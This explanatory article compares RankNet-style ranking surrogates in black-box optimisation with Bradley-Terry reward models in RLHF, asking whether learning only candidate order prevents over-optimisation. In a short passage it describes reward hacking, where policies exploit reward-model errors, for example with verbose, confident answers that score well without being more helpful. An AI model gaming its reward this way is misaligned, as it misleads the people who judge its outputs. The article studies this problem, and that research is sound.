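# Pairwise ranking surrogates as reward models: does learning only the order of candidates prevent over-optimisation?

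## Proxy scores, rankings and over-optimisation

Optimisation means searching a set of candidates for the one that does best on some objective. Often the objective has no known formula, so engineers can only measure it one candidate at a time, and each measurement requires hours of computing, a laboratory experiment or a human judge's attention. The usual remedy is to fit a model to the existing measurements and search for candidates that score highly under the model. The true objective is called the gold score, and the model's output is called the proxy score.

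Two fields depend on substituting a learned model for the true objective. In black-box optimisation, which deals with objectives that can only be measured, engineers call this model a surrogate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to people's preferences, it is called a reward model. Some surrogates and the standard RLHF reward model learn from pairs of candidates in which the better one is labelled. A model that has learned only the order of the candidates, and not how good each one is, might give an optimiser less to exploit than a model of absolute scores, depending on what the optimiser does with the score.

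### Costly objectives and their stand-ins

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes drug discovery, material design and chip design as black-box problems, meaning that the optimiser has neither a formula for the objective nor its derivatives. *A RankNet-Inspired Surrogate-Assisted Hybrid Metaheuristic for Expensive Coverage Optimization* (Wu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows how long such problems can take to solve. The task is to choose sites for directional sensors in mountainous country, and the pan and tilt of each sensor, so that the network covers as many important targets as possible. Scoring a single layout means checking, for every pair of sensor and target, whether the terrain blocks the line of sight. With 100 candidate sites and 30,000 targets, solving the problem takes more than 280 hours. Evolutionary algorithms,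 the usual tool, add to the computing time because they score a whole population of layouts in every generation. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network that takes two layouts and predicts which is better.

Human preference labels are expensive, and RLHF reduces the expense by collecting them first and reusing them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that researchers need many labels to estimate how often people would prefer one text to another, and more still when the two differ only slightly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* lists four steps: train an initial summarisation model, collect human comparisons between summaries, train a reward model to predict which summary people prefer, and fine-tune the summariser by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. The reward models in *Learning to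 summarize from human feedback* (2020) learned from between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. A trained reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), and it can be used as many times as needed. Its training loss, the pairwise logistic loss, depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses.

Checking whether a proxy reward model has gone wrong requires the gold score, and therefore more human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They could then compute the gold score of any response without asking people to judge it. However, the gold score in such a study measures agreement with another model, so the results apply to human judgement only to the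 extent that the large model errs and varies as people do.

### Online search and offline optimisation

An online search keeps querying the gold score as it runs. Wu and colleagues first measure twice as many layouts as the problem has dimensions, or 600 for their largest instances. The algorithm then breeds new layouts, uses the surrogate to screen them, and runs real evaluations on a handful. It adds the results to an archive, from which it later retrains the surrogate. When the budget of real evaluations runs out, the algorithm returns the best layout it has found. If the surrogate overrates a layout that then gets a real evaluation, the search wastes one measurement but adds that layout's gold score to the archive.

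Offline optimisation has no such correction. The optimiser receives a fixed dataset of candidates with their gold scores, such as a list of superconducting materials with their critical temperatures, and must propose a better candidate without taking new measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "zero-round" version of active learning, in which the algorithm chooses its next measurement. An online optimiser has reason to explore regions where its predictions are uncertain, because measurements there are informative, but an offline optimiser should avoid them because an overestimated score will go undetected until the final design reaches the laboratory.

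RLHF does not fit neatly into this division. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, class standard RLHF as online because the language model generates new responses throughout training. But in the basic recipe, the reward model that scores those responses has learned only from comparisons people made beforehand. If "online" means that the optimiser consults the gold score again during optimisation, basic RLHF is offline, and it becomes online only when developers collect new preference labels during training. Kim and colleagues also see a similarity between RLHF and offline optimisation, and suggest that cautious techniques from offline design could help prevent the exploitation of reward models.

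### Over-optimisation

A proxy score is useful as long as raising it also raises the gold score. Over-optimisation is the stage at which raising the proxy score further lowers the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it in nearly the same terms and treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

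In the summarisation work, researchers trained several summarisers against one reward model, optimising some much harder than others, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted, and under the strongest optimisation its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The same thing happened when the researchers optimised ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of word overlap between a summary and a reference text. ROUGE is a fixed formula, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

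Gold scores can fall short of proxy scores without over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Candidates with the highest proxy scores will tend to have high noise as well as high gold scores, so their gold scores will be lower than the proxy predicts. Gao and colleagues show that in this case the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points for each extra proxy point, where X is the gold score and Z the noise. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. An actual decline in the gold score therefore needs some further explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or a proxy that is inaccurate for particular kinds of candidate.

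The second possibility arises because a model can be accurate for almost all candidates and badly wrong about a few. If the model scores those few too high, an optimiser looking for the highest score will tend to find them. Qian and colleagues note that a model can be accurate on average but inaccurate around the optimum, the region the optimiser is trying to reach. For language models, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Design researchers call this exploitation of model errors objective hacking, and language-model researchers call it reward hacking.

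### Four ways to use a proxy score

An evolutionary algorithm makes offspring by altering and recombining its current candidates. The simplest use of a surrogate is to select which offspring to evaluate for real. In the global phase of the search by Wu and colleagues, the network only has to predict which of two layouts is better. It compares each offspring with every parent, and the algorithm adds up the predictions and measures the three offspring with the best totals. Wu and colleagues chose three rather than one to allow for some error in the model.

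Gradient ascent asks for more. Where candidates are vectors of numbers and the surrogate f is differentiable, the optimiser starts from a known design and repeatedly moves it uphill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the design after t steps, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇f(xₜ) points in the direction in which the proxy score rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The search stops after a chosen number of steps and returns the current design. This is the most common method in offline work, and it easily moves a design away from the surrogate's training data.

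With language models the thing to be optimised is usually a policy, that is, a model that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the reference policy, the model before optimisation, gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the same probability after optimisation. The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

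KL(π‖π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL divergence between the two policies is zero when they agree, and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one would rarely have given. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Developers monitor it because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept its earlier abilities, and because the reward model is more reliable on responses like those it was trained on.

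Best-of-n is the easiest way to move a policy, and it involves no training at all. Draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for its cost in KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, suppose we rank all the responses the reference policy might give by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of new to old probability. Under the new distribution, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

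The divergence given by the formula rises slowly, from about 0.19 nats for n = 2 to 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Even at n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, it is only about 10 nats. Strictly, the formula gives an upper bound. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues disprove the equality with a model that has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The true divergence there never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that the same response hardly ever appears twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long free-form answers δ is usually tiny and the formula is accurate, but for one-word answers it may be far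 off. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also derives the formula as an upper bound, using order statistics. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the scores, because best-of-n uses the proxy only to rank responses.

The fourth use is policy-gradient training, the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. As Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, set out the standard pipeline, the training objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

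maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π‖π₀)

The temperature τ, a positive number, fixes the price of each nat. Some researchers, Aouad and colleagues among them, impose a cap on the divergence instead of a price; for most purposes the two come to the same thing, each cap corresponding to some value of τ. The problem has an exact solution. Calling the best policy q,

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

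where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. In words, the optimum takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by the exponential of its reward over the temperature. If one response scores higher than another by exactly τ, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7; if it scores higher by 3τ, by a factor of about 20. A high temperature therefore leaves the policy close to where it began, and a very low one piles nearly all the probability onto the top-scoring response. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approaches this solution, but it shows what the training is aiming at, and the size of the score differences is part of the target.

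Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both when it first improves a language model and when it later over-optimises it. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect reward, and a small, well-targeted change can affect it greatly. They conclude that KL divergence is suitable for comparisons within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

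### The question and three answers

A proxy makes an order error when it ranks a pair of candidates the wrong way round, and a scale error when it gets the order right but the size of a score wrong. If over-optimisation comes mainly from scale errors, a proxy used only for its order should resist it. But if it comes from order errors, a ranking can be exploited much as a score can. The literature gives three answers to whether a reward model built like a pairwise ranking surrogate would be harder to exploit than one that gives absolute scores.

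One view is that a surrogate only needs to learn the order of designs. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) argues that a surrogate which ranks all designs correctly has its maximum at the same design as the gold score, however inaccurate its numbers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that the size of differences also matters, because a language model in training must trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another, and a record of which response won cannot show how much each is worth. A third view is that data and coverage limit how well a surrogate can perform, whatever form its score takes. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) prefers ranking to regression but traces the dominant error to the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal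 designs.

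## RankNet and Bradley-Terry train with the same loss

The ranking surrogate that Wu and colleagues built follows RankNet, a method for ordering web search results. The standard RLHF reward model follows a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing taste tests. When the labels record only which candidate won, both methods minimise the same function, the pairwise logistic loss. So if a ranking surrogate is harder to exploit than a Bradley-Terry reward model, something other than the loss must explain the difference.

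### Bradley and Terry's model of comparisons

Bradley and Terry wanted to compare items that have no natural scale of measurement. In one of their examples, two judges tasted pork roasts from pigs on three different diets. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, restates the model. Each item i has a positive number wᵢ, its worth, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

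An item with three times the worth of another therefore wins three comparisons in four. Multiplying every worth by the same number changes none of these probabilities, so Bradley fixes the scale by making the worths add up to 1. He credits the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have been the first to propose it, for chess players in 1929.

Reward models give scores that can be negative as well as positive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets from worths to scores by writing wᵢ = exp(rᵢ). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

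P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly 1. Multiplying all the worths by a constant is equivalent to adding a constant to all the scores.

To fit the scores, choose the ones that make the observed outcomes most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison, and taking minus its logarithm turns the product into a sum. A comparison in which response y₁ beat response y₂ on prompt x contributes

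−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train neural networks on people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to chess Elo ratings, where the difference in two players' points also estimates the chance of a win. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the same loss to a wide range of written responses. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the loss is the average over those pairs.

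### RankNet's route to the same formula

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) wanted a neural network that would put documents in the right order for a search query. They had 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 documents, and human ratings of some of those documents. They saw no reason to make the network reproduce the ratings themselves.

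RankNet gives each document a score s. For a pair of documents, write d = sᵢ − sⱼ for the difference between their scores, and T for the target probability that document i should rank above document j. The network's own probability is P = σ(d), and the cost is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

C = −T log P − (1 − T) log(1 − P)

With binary labels, RankNet's cost is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. If i should certainly rank above j, then T = 1, the second term vanishes, and the cost is −log σ(d). If j should certainly rank above i, then T = 0 and the cost is −log σ(−d), which is the same expression with the documents exchanged.

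RankNet also allows targets between 0 and 1. For a tie, Burges and colleagues set the target to one half, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In their test on artificial data, the network ordered about 69% of test pairs correctly whether or not its training data included ties. RLHF can use the same target for ties. Bradley's version of the model has no ties, but Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly when a person judged two clips equally good.

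Neither Bradley-Terry worths nor finite RankNet scores can reproduce a ranking in which A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C. Burges and colleagues treat this as a limitation of Bradley-Terry that their own model does not share. In Bradley-Terry, B would need a worth of zero to lose every time to A, and could not then be sure of beating C. RankNet fails too, because the sigmoid reaches 1 only when the difference between scores is infinite. Both models can get arbitrarily close to certainty by spreading the scores further apart.

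### Why the loss is not order-only

The pairwise logistic loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. In RLHF the two responses usually answer the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. The same is true of RankNet for each query, since it compares documents only within a query. InstructGPT's developers removed one overall constant by shifting the scores so that those of labeller-written responses averaged zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that such relative scores make it hard to set a threshold above which a response counts as good.

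Stretching the scores changes the loss even though the order stays the same. When the difference between two scores grows from 1 to 3, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.049 if the pair is correctly ordered and rises from 1.313 to 3.049 if it is in the wrong order.

A model with a worse ranking can have a lower loss. Suppose one model orders three pairs correctly, each by a margin of 0.1. Its average loss is 0.644. Another model orders two of the pairs correctly, each by a margin of 3, and the third incorrectly by 0.5. Its average loss is 0.357.

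The gradient also depends on the size of the score gap d. Differentiating −log σ(d) with respect to d gives −(1 − σ(d)), so each training step pushes the better candidate's score up and the worse one's down in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order. This probability is 0.95 for a pair misordered by 3, 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 for a pair correctly ordered by 3. The gradient shrinks as d increases but never reaches zero.

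The zero-one pairwise loss depends only on order. It counts the pairs in the wrong order, so no monotone rescaling of the scores changes it. But a small change in the scores usually changes no pair's order, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. The logistic loss is a smooth substitute, and its smoothness makes it depend on the size of the score differences as well as their order. Divided by log 2, it is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a very low logistic loss guarantees few order errors on the training pairs.

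### What noisy labels reveal

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and a fraction p of them prefer the first. The pushes from the two groups balance when σ(d) = p, that is, when

d = log(p / (1 − p))

A response that wins 73% of the time therefore ends up about 1 point ahead, and one that wins 95% of the time about 2.9 points ahead. In Bradley's taste-test data, one version of a product beat another in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73%, which by itself implies a gap of 1.0. The model fitted to all four versions gives a gap of 0.8, because each version has only one worth, which must also fit its results against the others.

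Disagreement among the judges gives the scores a scale. If the better response always won, a slight advantage and an enormous one would produce identical data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for agents that act over many steps, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people can compare stretches of behaviour of any length, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula at a known noise level, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons without errors never fix the scale of the reward, and in some environments they determine only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are positive.

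Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain what that form requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with some bias, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's 1927 model. Under that model, win rates of 73% and 95% correspond to gaps of 0.61 and 1.64, a ratio of 2.7, compared with 3.0 under Bradley-Terry. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications, and the choice between them hardly matters for moderate win rates.

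The assumed relation between reward gaps and win rates matters more when one clip almost always wins. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. No clip can then win more than 95% of comparisons, so a 95% win rate implies an infinite gap, where plain Bradley-Terry gives 2.9. At a 73% win rate, the gap rises only from 1.0 to 1.1. The largest gaps therefore depend on the assumed rate of careless mistakes, which is hard to check from the comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum also object that even correct choice frequencies can misstate how much a choice matters.

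The rate at which labellers agree also differs from a win rate. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If the more popular response in every pair won with the same probability p, two labellers would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 72.6% agreement would mean that p was about 84%. Under Bradley-Terry, that corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6, whereas treating 72.6% as the win rate would give a gap of about 1.

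### What sets the scale when the labels are consistent

Opposing votes can balance only if comparisons are repeated, and reward-model datasets seldom repeat them. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once. The network can still learn a win rate by generalising across similar pairs. But a network flexible enough to fit each label separately can fit noisy labels as if they were consistent, and then nothing in the loss stops the gaps between scores from growing.

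Bradley describes the simplest case, a hypothetical in which two of the four products won every comparison with the other two. The estimated worths of the losing pair then fall to zero, so their rewards, which are the logarithms of the worths, fall to minus infinity. The judges still disagreed within each pair, so the ratio of its two worths remains finite. One dataset can therefore determine some reward gaps while leaving others to grow without limit.

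*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast the scores grow in models trained by gradient descent. If a reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, its pairwise loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the better and the worse response. The data are separable if some set of weights orders every pair correctly. Multiplying such weights by a number greater than 1 widens the score gap in every pair and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

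Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps the weights have grown in proportion to log t, while their direction converges to the one that separates the closest pairs by the widest margin. The gap for those pairs grows roughly as log t, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3 points. The direction determines the order of the candidates and converges very slowly, while the scale keeps growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, where finite solutions exist. A regression surrogate's scale depends on the measured values it has to match, whereas the scale of a pairwise model with consistent labels depends on the length of training and any penalty on large weights.

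The theorem covers linear models and a restricted kind of deep network, but large reward models also reach very low losses. In the experiments of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models ordered more than 99% of their training pairs correctly after five passes through the data. The training loss was below 0.04 for general chat and below 0.005 for mathematics. Because the loss is convex, those figures imply average reward gaps of at least 3.2 and 5.3 points, equivalent to win rates of 96% and 99.5%. The paper divides rewards by their standard deviation before comparing models because the scale differs arbitrarily between reward models.

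Developers can limit the reward scale in several ways. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also rescaled the finished rewards to a constant standard deviation. InstructGPT's developers found that their reward model overfit after a single pass over shuffled pairs, and fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty to the reward model's loss and proves that the optimal predicted preference then stays short of certainty. The paper calls the drift towards certainty over-optimisation, but this drift occurs while the reward model is being fitted, before any policy is trained against it. A reward model with a finite scale may still rank unfamiliar responses incorrectly.

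Labels can also record magnitude directly, if annotators rate how strongly they prefer the winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways to use this strength, m. The margin loss subtracts m from the score difference before applying the sigmoid. The scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by m, so a preference of strength 3 counts as much as three identical comparisons. For a pair that the model orders correctly by 1 point, the ordinary loss is 0.313 however strong the preference. With a strength of 3, the margin loss is 2.127 and the scaled loss is 0.940. Both losses still fall as the score difference grows, so on separable data neither determines the scale of the scores.

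### Scorers and comparators

The models discussed so far are scorers, networks that give each candidate its own number. A scorer trains on pairs but can then evaluate a candidate alone. A comparator takes two candidates as input and predicts which is better. People call both "pairwise" models, but the difference matters when an optimiser has to choose among many candidates.

Burges and colleagues chose a model that scores each document separately because it is faster. Scoring 1,000 documents takes 1,000 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly criticises language-model judges that require pairs as input as awkward for best-of-n. It also lists PairRM as a trained reward model that takes two responses at a time, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, which takes one.

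If a scorer ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. The Bradley-Terry formula also fixes the strength of that last preference. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. A comparator doesn't have to follow either rule. Calandriello and colleagues define a general preference function whose only condition is that the probabilities of y beating y′ and of y′ beating y add up to 1, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

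A scorer cannot fit such a cycle, because the three score differences around it must add to zero and so cannot all be positive. Its lowest average loss is log 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches by giving A, B and C equal scores, while a comparator can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. That flexibility is no advantage when the gold score is a single number, such as the coverage of a sensor network, because such a score has no cycles and any cycle in the surrogate is an error. It can help when the objective is a group's preferences, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each member is consistent, and a scorer trained on the group's choices cannot represent that cycle.

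Wu and colleagues formed every ordered pair from their archive, which gave 359,400 pairs for the 600 initial layouts of the largest problems. They enlarged this set tenfold by reordering the sites within each layout, then trained their comparator on it for ten passes. An optimiser that uses a comparator needs a way to choose between candidates from its pairwise predictions. Summing each offspring's predictions gives totals that always form a ranking, even if the separate comparisons form cycles. If the predictions came from differences between a scorer's scores, the summing would be unnecessary, because the totals would rank the offspring exactly as their scores do.

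### Labels, loss and optimiser

The term "ranking-based" is ambiguous because a method can discard magnitude in the labels, the loss or the optimiser. The table covers Bradley-Terry reward models trained on ordinary binary labels.

| Method | Does magnitude enter through the labels? | Does it enter through the loss? | Does it enter through the optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet-style surrogate in evolutionary search, as in Wu and colleagues | No. The real evaluations decide which layout is better, and the label omits by how much. | Yes. The cross-entropy depends on how confident each prediction is, and the number of training passes limits that confidence. | Only within the vote. The totals add up confident and hesitant predictions, but selection uses just their order. |
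| Bradley-Terry reward model with best-of-n | Indirectly. Each label names a winner, and disagreement across similar pairs reveals win rates. | Yes. The loss depends on score differences. | No. The highest-scoring response wins by any margin. |
| Bradley-Terry reward model with policy gradient | Indirectly, in the same way as for best-of-n. | Yes. The loss depends on score differences. | Yes. The training objective weighs reward differences against the KL penalty. |

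## The case that a correct order is enough

An optimiser that returns a single design only has to find the best one, and a correct ranking is enough to identify it. Tan and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect in the ICLR 2025 version of their paper. Researchers in evolutionary computing had designed search methods around the same idea many years earlier, and others have since applied it to reward models. On this view, errors in the scale of the scores are harmless, so a surrogate that learns only from comparisons loses no information needed for optimisation.

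### A surrogate without order errors

Let f(x) be the gold score of design x and f̂(x) the surrogate's score. If there is a strictly increasing function h such that f̂(x) = h(f(x)) for every design, then f and f̂ have the same maximisers.

To prove it, suppose first that x* maximises f, so f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x. Applying h to both sides preserves the inequality, so f̂(x*) ≥ f̂(x) for every x, and x* also maximises f̂. Now suppose that x′ does not maximise f. Then some design x has f(x) > f(x′), and applying h gives f̂(x) > f̂(x′), so x′ does not maximise f̂ either.

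The proof doesn't limit how far a surrogate's scores can be from the gold scores. Suppose two designs have gold scores of 1.00 and 1.01. A surrogate that scores them 100 and 200 picks the better design, despite a mean squared error of about 24,700. If a second surrogate scores them 1.01 and 1.00, its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but it picks the worse design. Engineers who train surrogates by minimising squared error would prefer the second surrogate.

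However, the theorem's assumption that f̂ = h(f) everywhere is strong, because it rules out all order errors, even on designs unlike any in the surrogate's training data. A very small proportion of wrongly ordered pairs can overturn the conclusion. A surrogate could rank a million designs perfectly except for putting the worst one at the top. It would order all but two in every million pairs correctly, but an optimiser that maximised it would return the worst design. The assumption is also stronger than necessary, since a surrogate that puts the best design first and shuffles the others still has the right maximiser. The harmful errors are those that lift a poor design to the top of the surrogate's ranking. The theorem shows that scale errors alone cannot do this, but it gives no reason to expect fewer order errors from a model trained on pairs.

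### Search methods that only compare

The case for ranking is clearest when the optimiser does not use magnitudes. *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates* (Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2010) uses one such optimiser, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws a population of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by gold score, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Replacing the gold score by its fourth root, or by any other monotone rescaling, leaves every ranking unchanged, so the search follows the same path. Users therefore need not tune the algorithm to the scale of the objective, and a result on one problem holds for all its rescaled versions.

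A regression surrogate breaks this invariance. A quadratic fitted to the gold score and another fitted to its fourth root may rank new candidates differently, because each fit depends on the values. The surrogate therefore makes the search sensitive to the scale of the objective, although the optimiser itself is not. Loshchilov and colleagues conclude that the surrogate should learn only from the ranks of the measured points. They credit the idea to Runarsson, who had already tried a rank-based surrogate in an evolutionary algorithm.

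Rescaling the gold score does not change the surrogate's training labels, and the optimiser makes the same choices if the surrogate's output is rescaled. The surrogate may still have an internal scale, as a RankNet model does, but the optimiser never uses it.

The surrogate is a ranking support vector machine. It sorts the measured points and finds the function of smallest norm that puts each point ahead of the next by a margin of at least 1, with a penalty for each violation. Constraining only neighbouring points keeps the problem manageable, because 100 points give 99 constraints instead of the 4,950 that all pairs would give. The penalties grow quadratically towards the top of the list, so mistakes about the best points are penalised most. In each generation, the algorithm draws 500 candidates, ranks them with the surrogate and samples the next population mostly from the top. It runs real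 evaluations on only a third as many points as the population contains.

Loshchilov and colleagues obtained almost identical results on Schwefel's function, a standard test function, and on its fourth root, once they had adjusted the stopping rule for the change of scale. Their method was roughly two to four times faster than plain CMA-ES on several benchmarks. It performed poorly on the Rastrigin function, which has many local optima, because the surrogate sped up convergence to one of them.

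Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, dealt with this weakness by monitoring order errors. After each batch of real evaluations, the new algorithm computes E, the fraction of new pairs that the surrogate had put in the wrong order. Zero means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guesswork. The next surrogate then runs without real evaluations for

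n = n_max · (τ − E) / τ

generations, rounded down, where n_max is the longest run allowed and τ is the error at which the surrogate becomes useless. On a ten-dimensional ellipsoid the error settled at about 10%. On another benchmark, Attractive Sector, the best setting was n = 0, which means not using the surrogate at all. So a surrogate that is immune to rescaling can still mislead a search, and the remedy was to check its order against fresh gold scores.

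### A RankNet surrogate for sensor placement

Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning in RI-SHM, a sensor-placement algorithm whose neural network learns from pairs of measured layouts. The algorithm minimises the weighted total of targets left uncovered. Before comparing two layouts, the network converts each into a set of short vectors and uses attention, a mechanism also used in language models, to relate the choice of sites to the sensors' angles.

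In each global round, a genetic algorithm breeds offspring, the network compares each one with 100 parents, and the three with the highest vote totals get a real evaluation. Wu and colleagues liken this vote to ensemble learning, in which averaging several models reduces the variance of a prediction. If the network had a 64% chance of getting each comparison right, and its errors were independent, a majority of 100 votes would be right more than 99% of the time. But all the votes come from one network, so if it overrates an offspring, it will probably do so against many of the parents. The true benefit must therefore be smaller.

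The search gradually moves away from the layouts on which the network first trained, so RI-SHM retrains the network, but only after more than ten new layouts have entered the archive and the best layout has improved. It pairs the new layouts with a sample of old ones, so ten of each give 100 new pairs. Including old layouts helps the network retain what it learned earlier. When the gold scores of the best layouts bunch together, RI-SHM switches from the broad, ranking-based search to a local search that refines the layouts using values predicted by an ordinary regression surrogate.

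With 2,000 real evaluations, RI-SHM outperformed four regression-based methods by up to 56.5% on the problems that Wu and colleagues tested. On one large problem it reached an average of 79 (lower is better), while its genetic algorithm without a surrogate reached 245 with the same number of evaluations and 68 with ten times as many. On another problem, removing the regression surrogate and its local search worsened the result from 77 to 86, and removing the ranking surrogate worsened it to 210.

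Wu and colleagues also tried three alternatives to the RankNet surrogate, with the local search switched off. Two of these, a ranking support vector machine and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), also learned from pairs. The third, a radial basis function network, predicted the objective itself. To measure accuracy, they trained all four on the initial archive and tested them on pairs involving new offspring. The table gives the range of accuracy over six problems and the final objective for three of them.

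| Surrogate | Pairs ordered correctly | Small problem | Medium problem | Large problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 62–66% | 14.8 | 43.8 | 88 |
| Ranking support vector machine | 58–60% | 23.6 | 56.5 | 129 |
| Random forest on pairs | 62–67% | 26.8 | 91.6 | 168 |
| Radial basis function network (regression) | 39–46% | 21.9 | 64.2 | 156 |

RankNet gave the best layouts on all six problems. Pairwise accuracy alone can't explain this, because the random forest was about as accurate and ended with far worse layouts. The regression network ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly, yet it finished ahead of the forest on five of the six problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the forest can identify better layouts but misses significant changes, so the search stagnates in local optima. Another, simpler reason may be that accuracy gives every pair equal weight, while the search depends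 on which three offspring rank highest. A forest that gives many offspring nearly the same total could be accurate overall and still choose poorly among the best ones.

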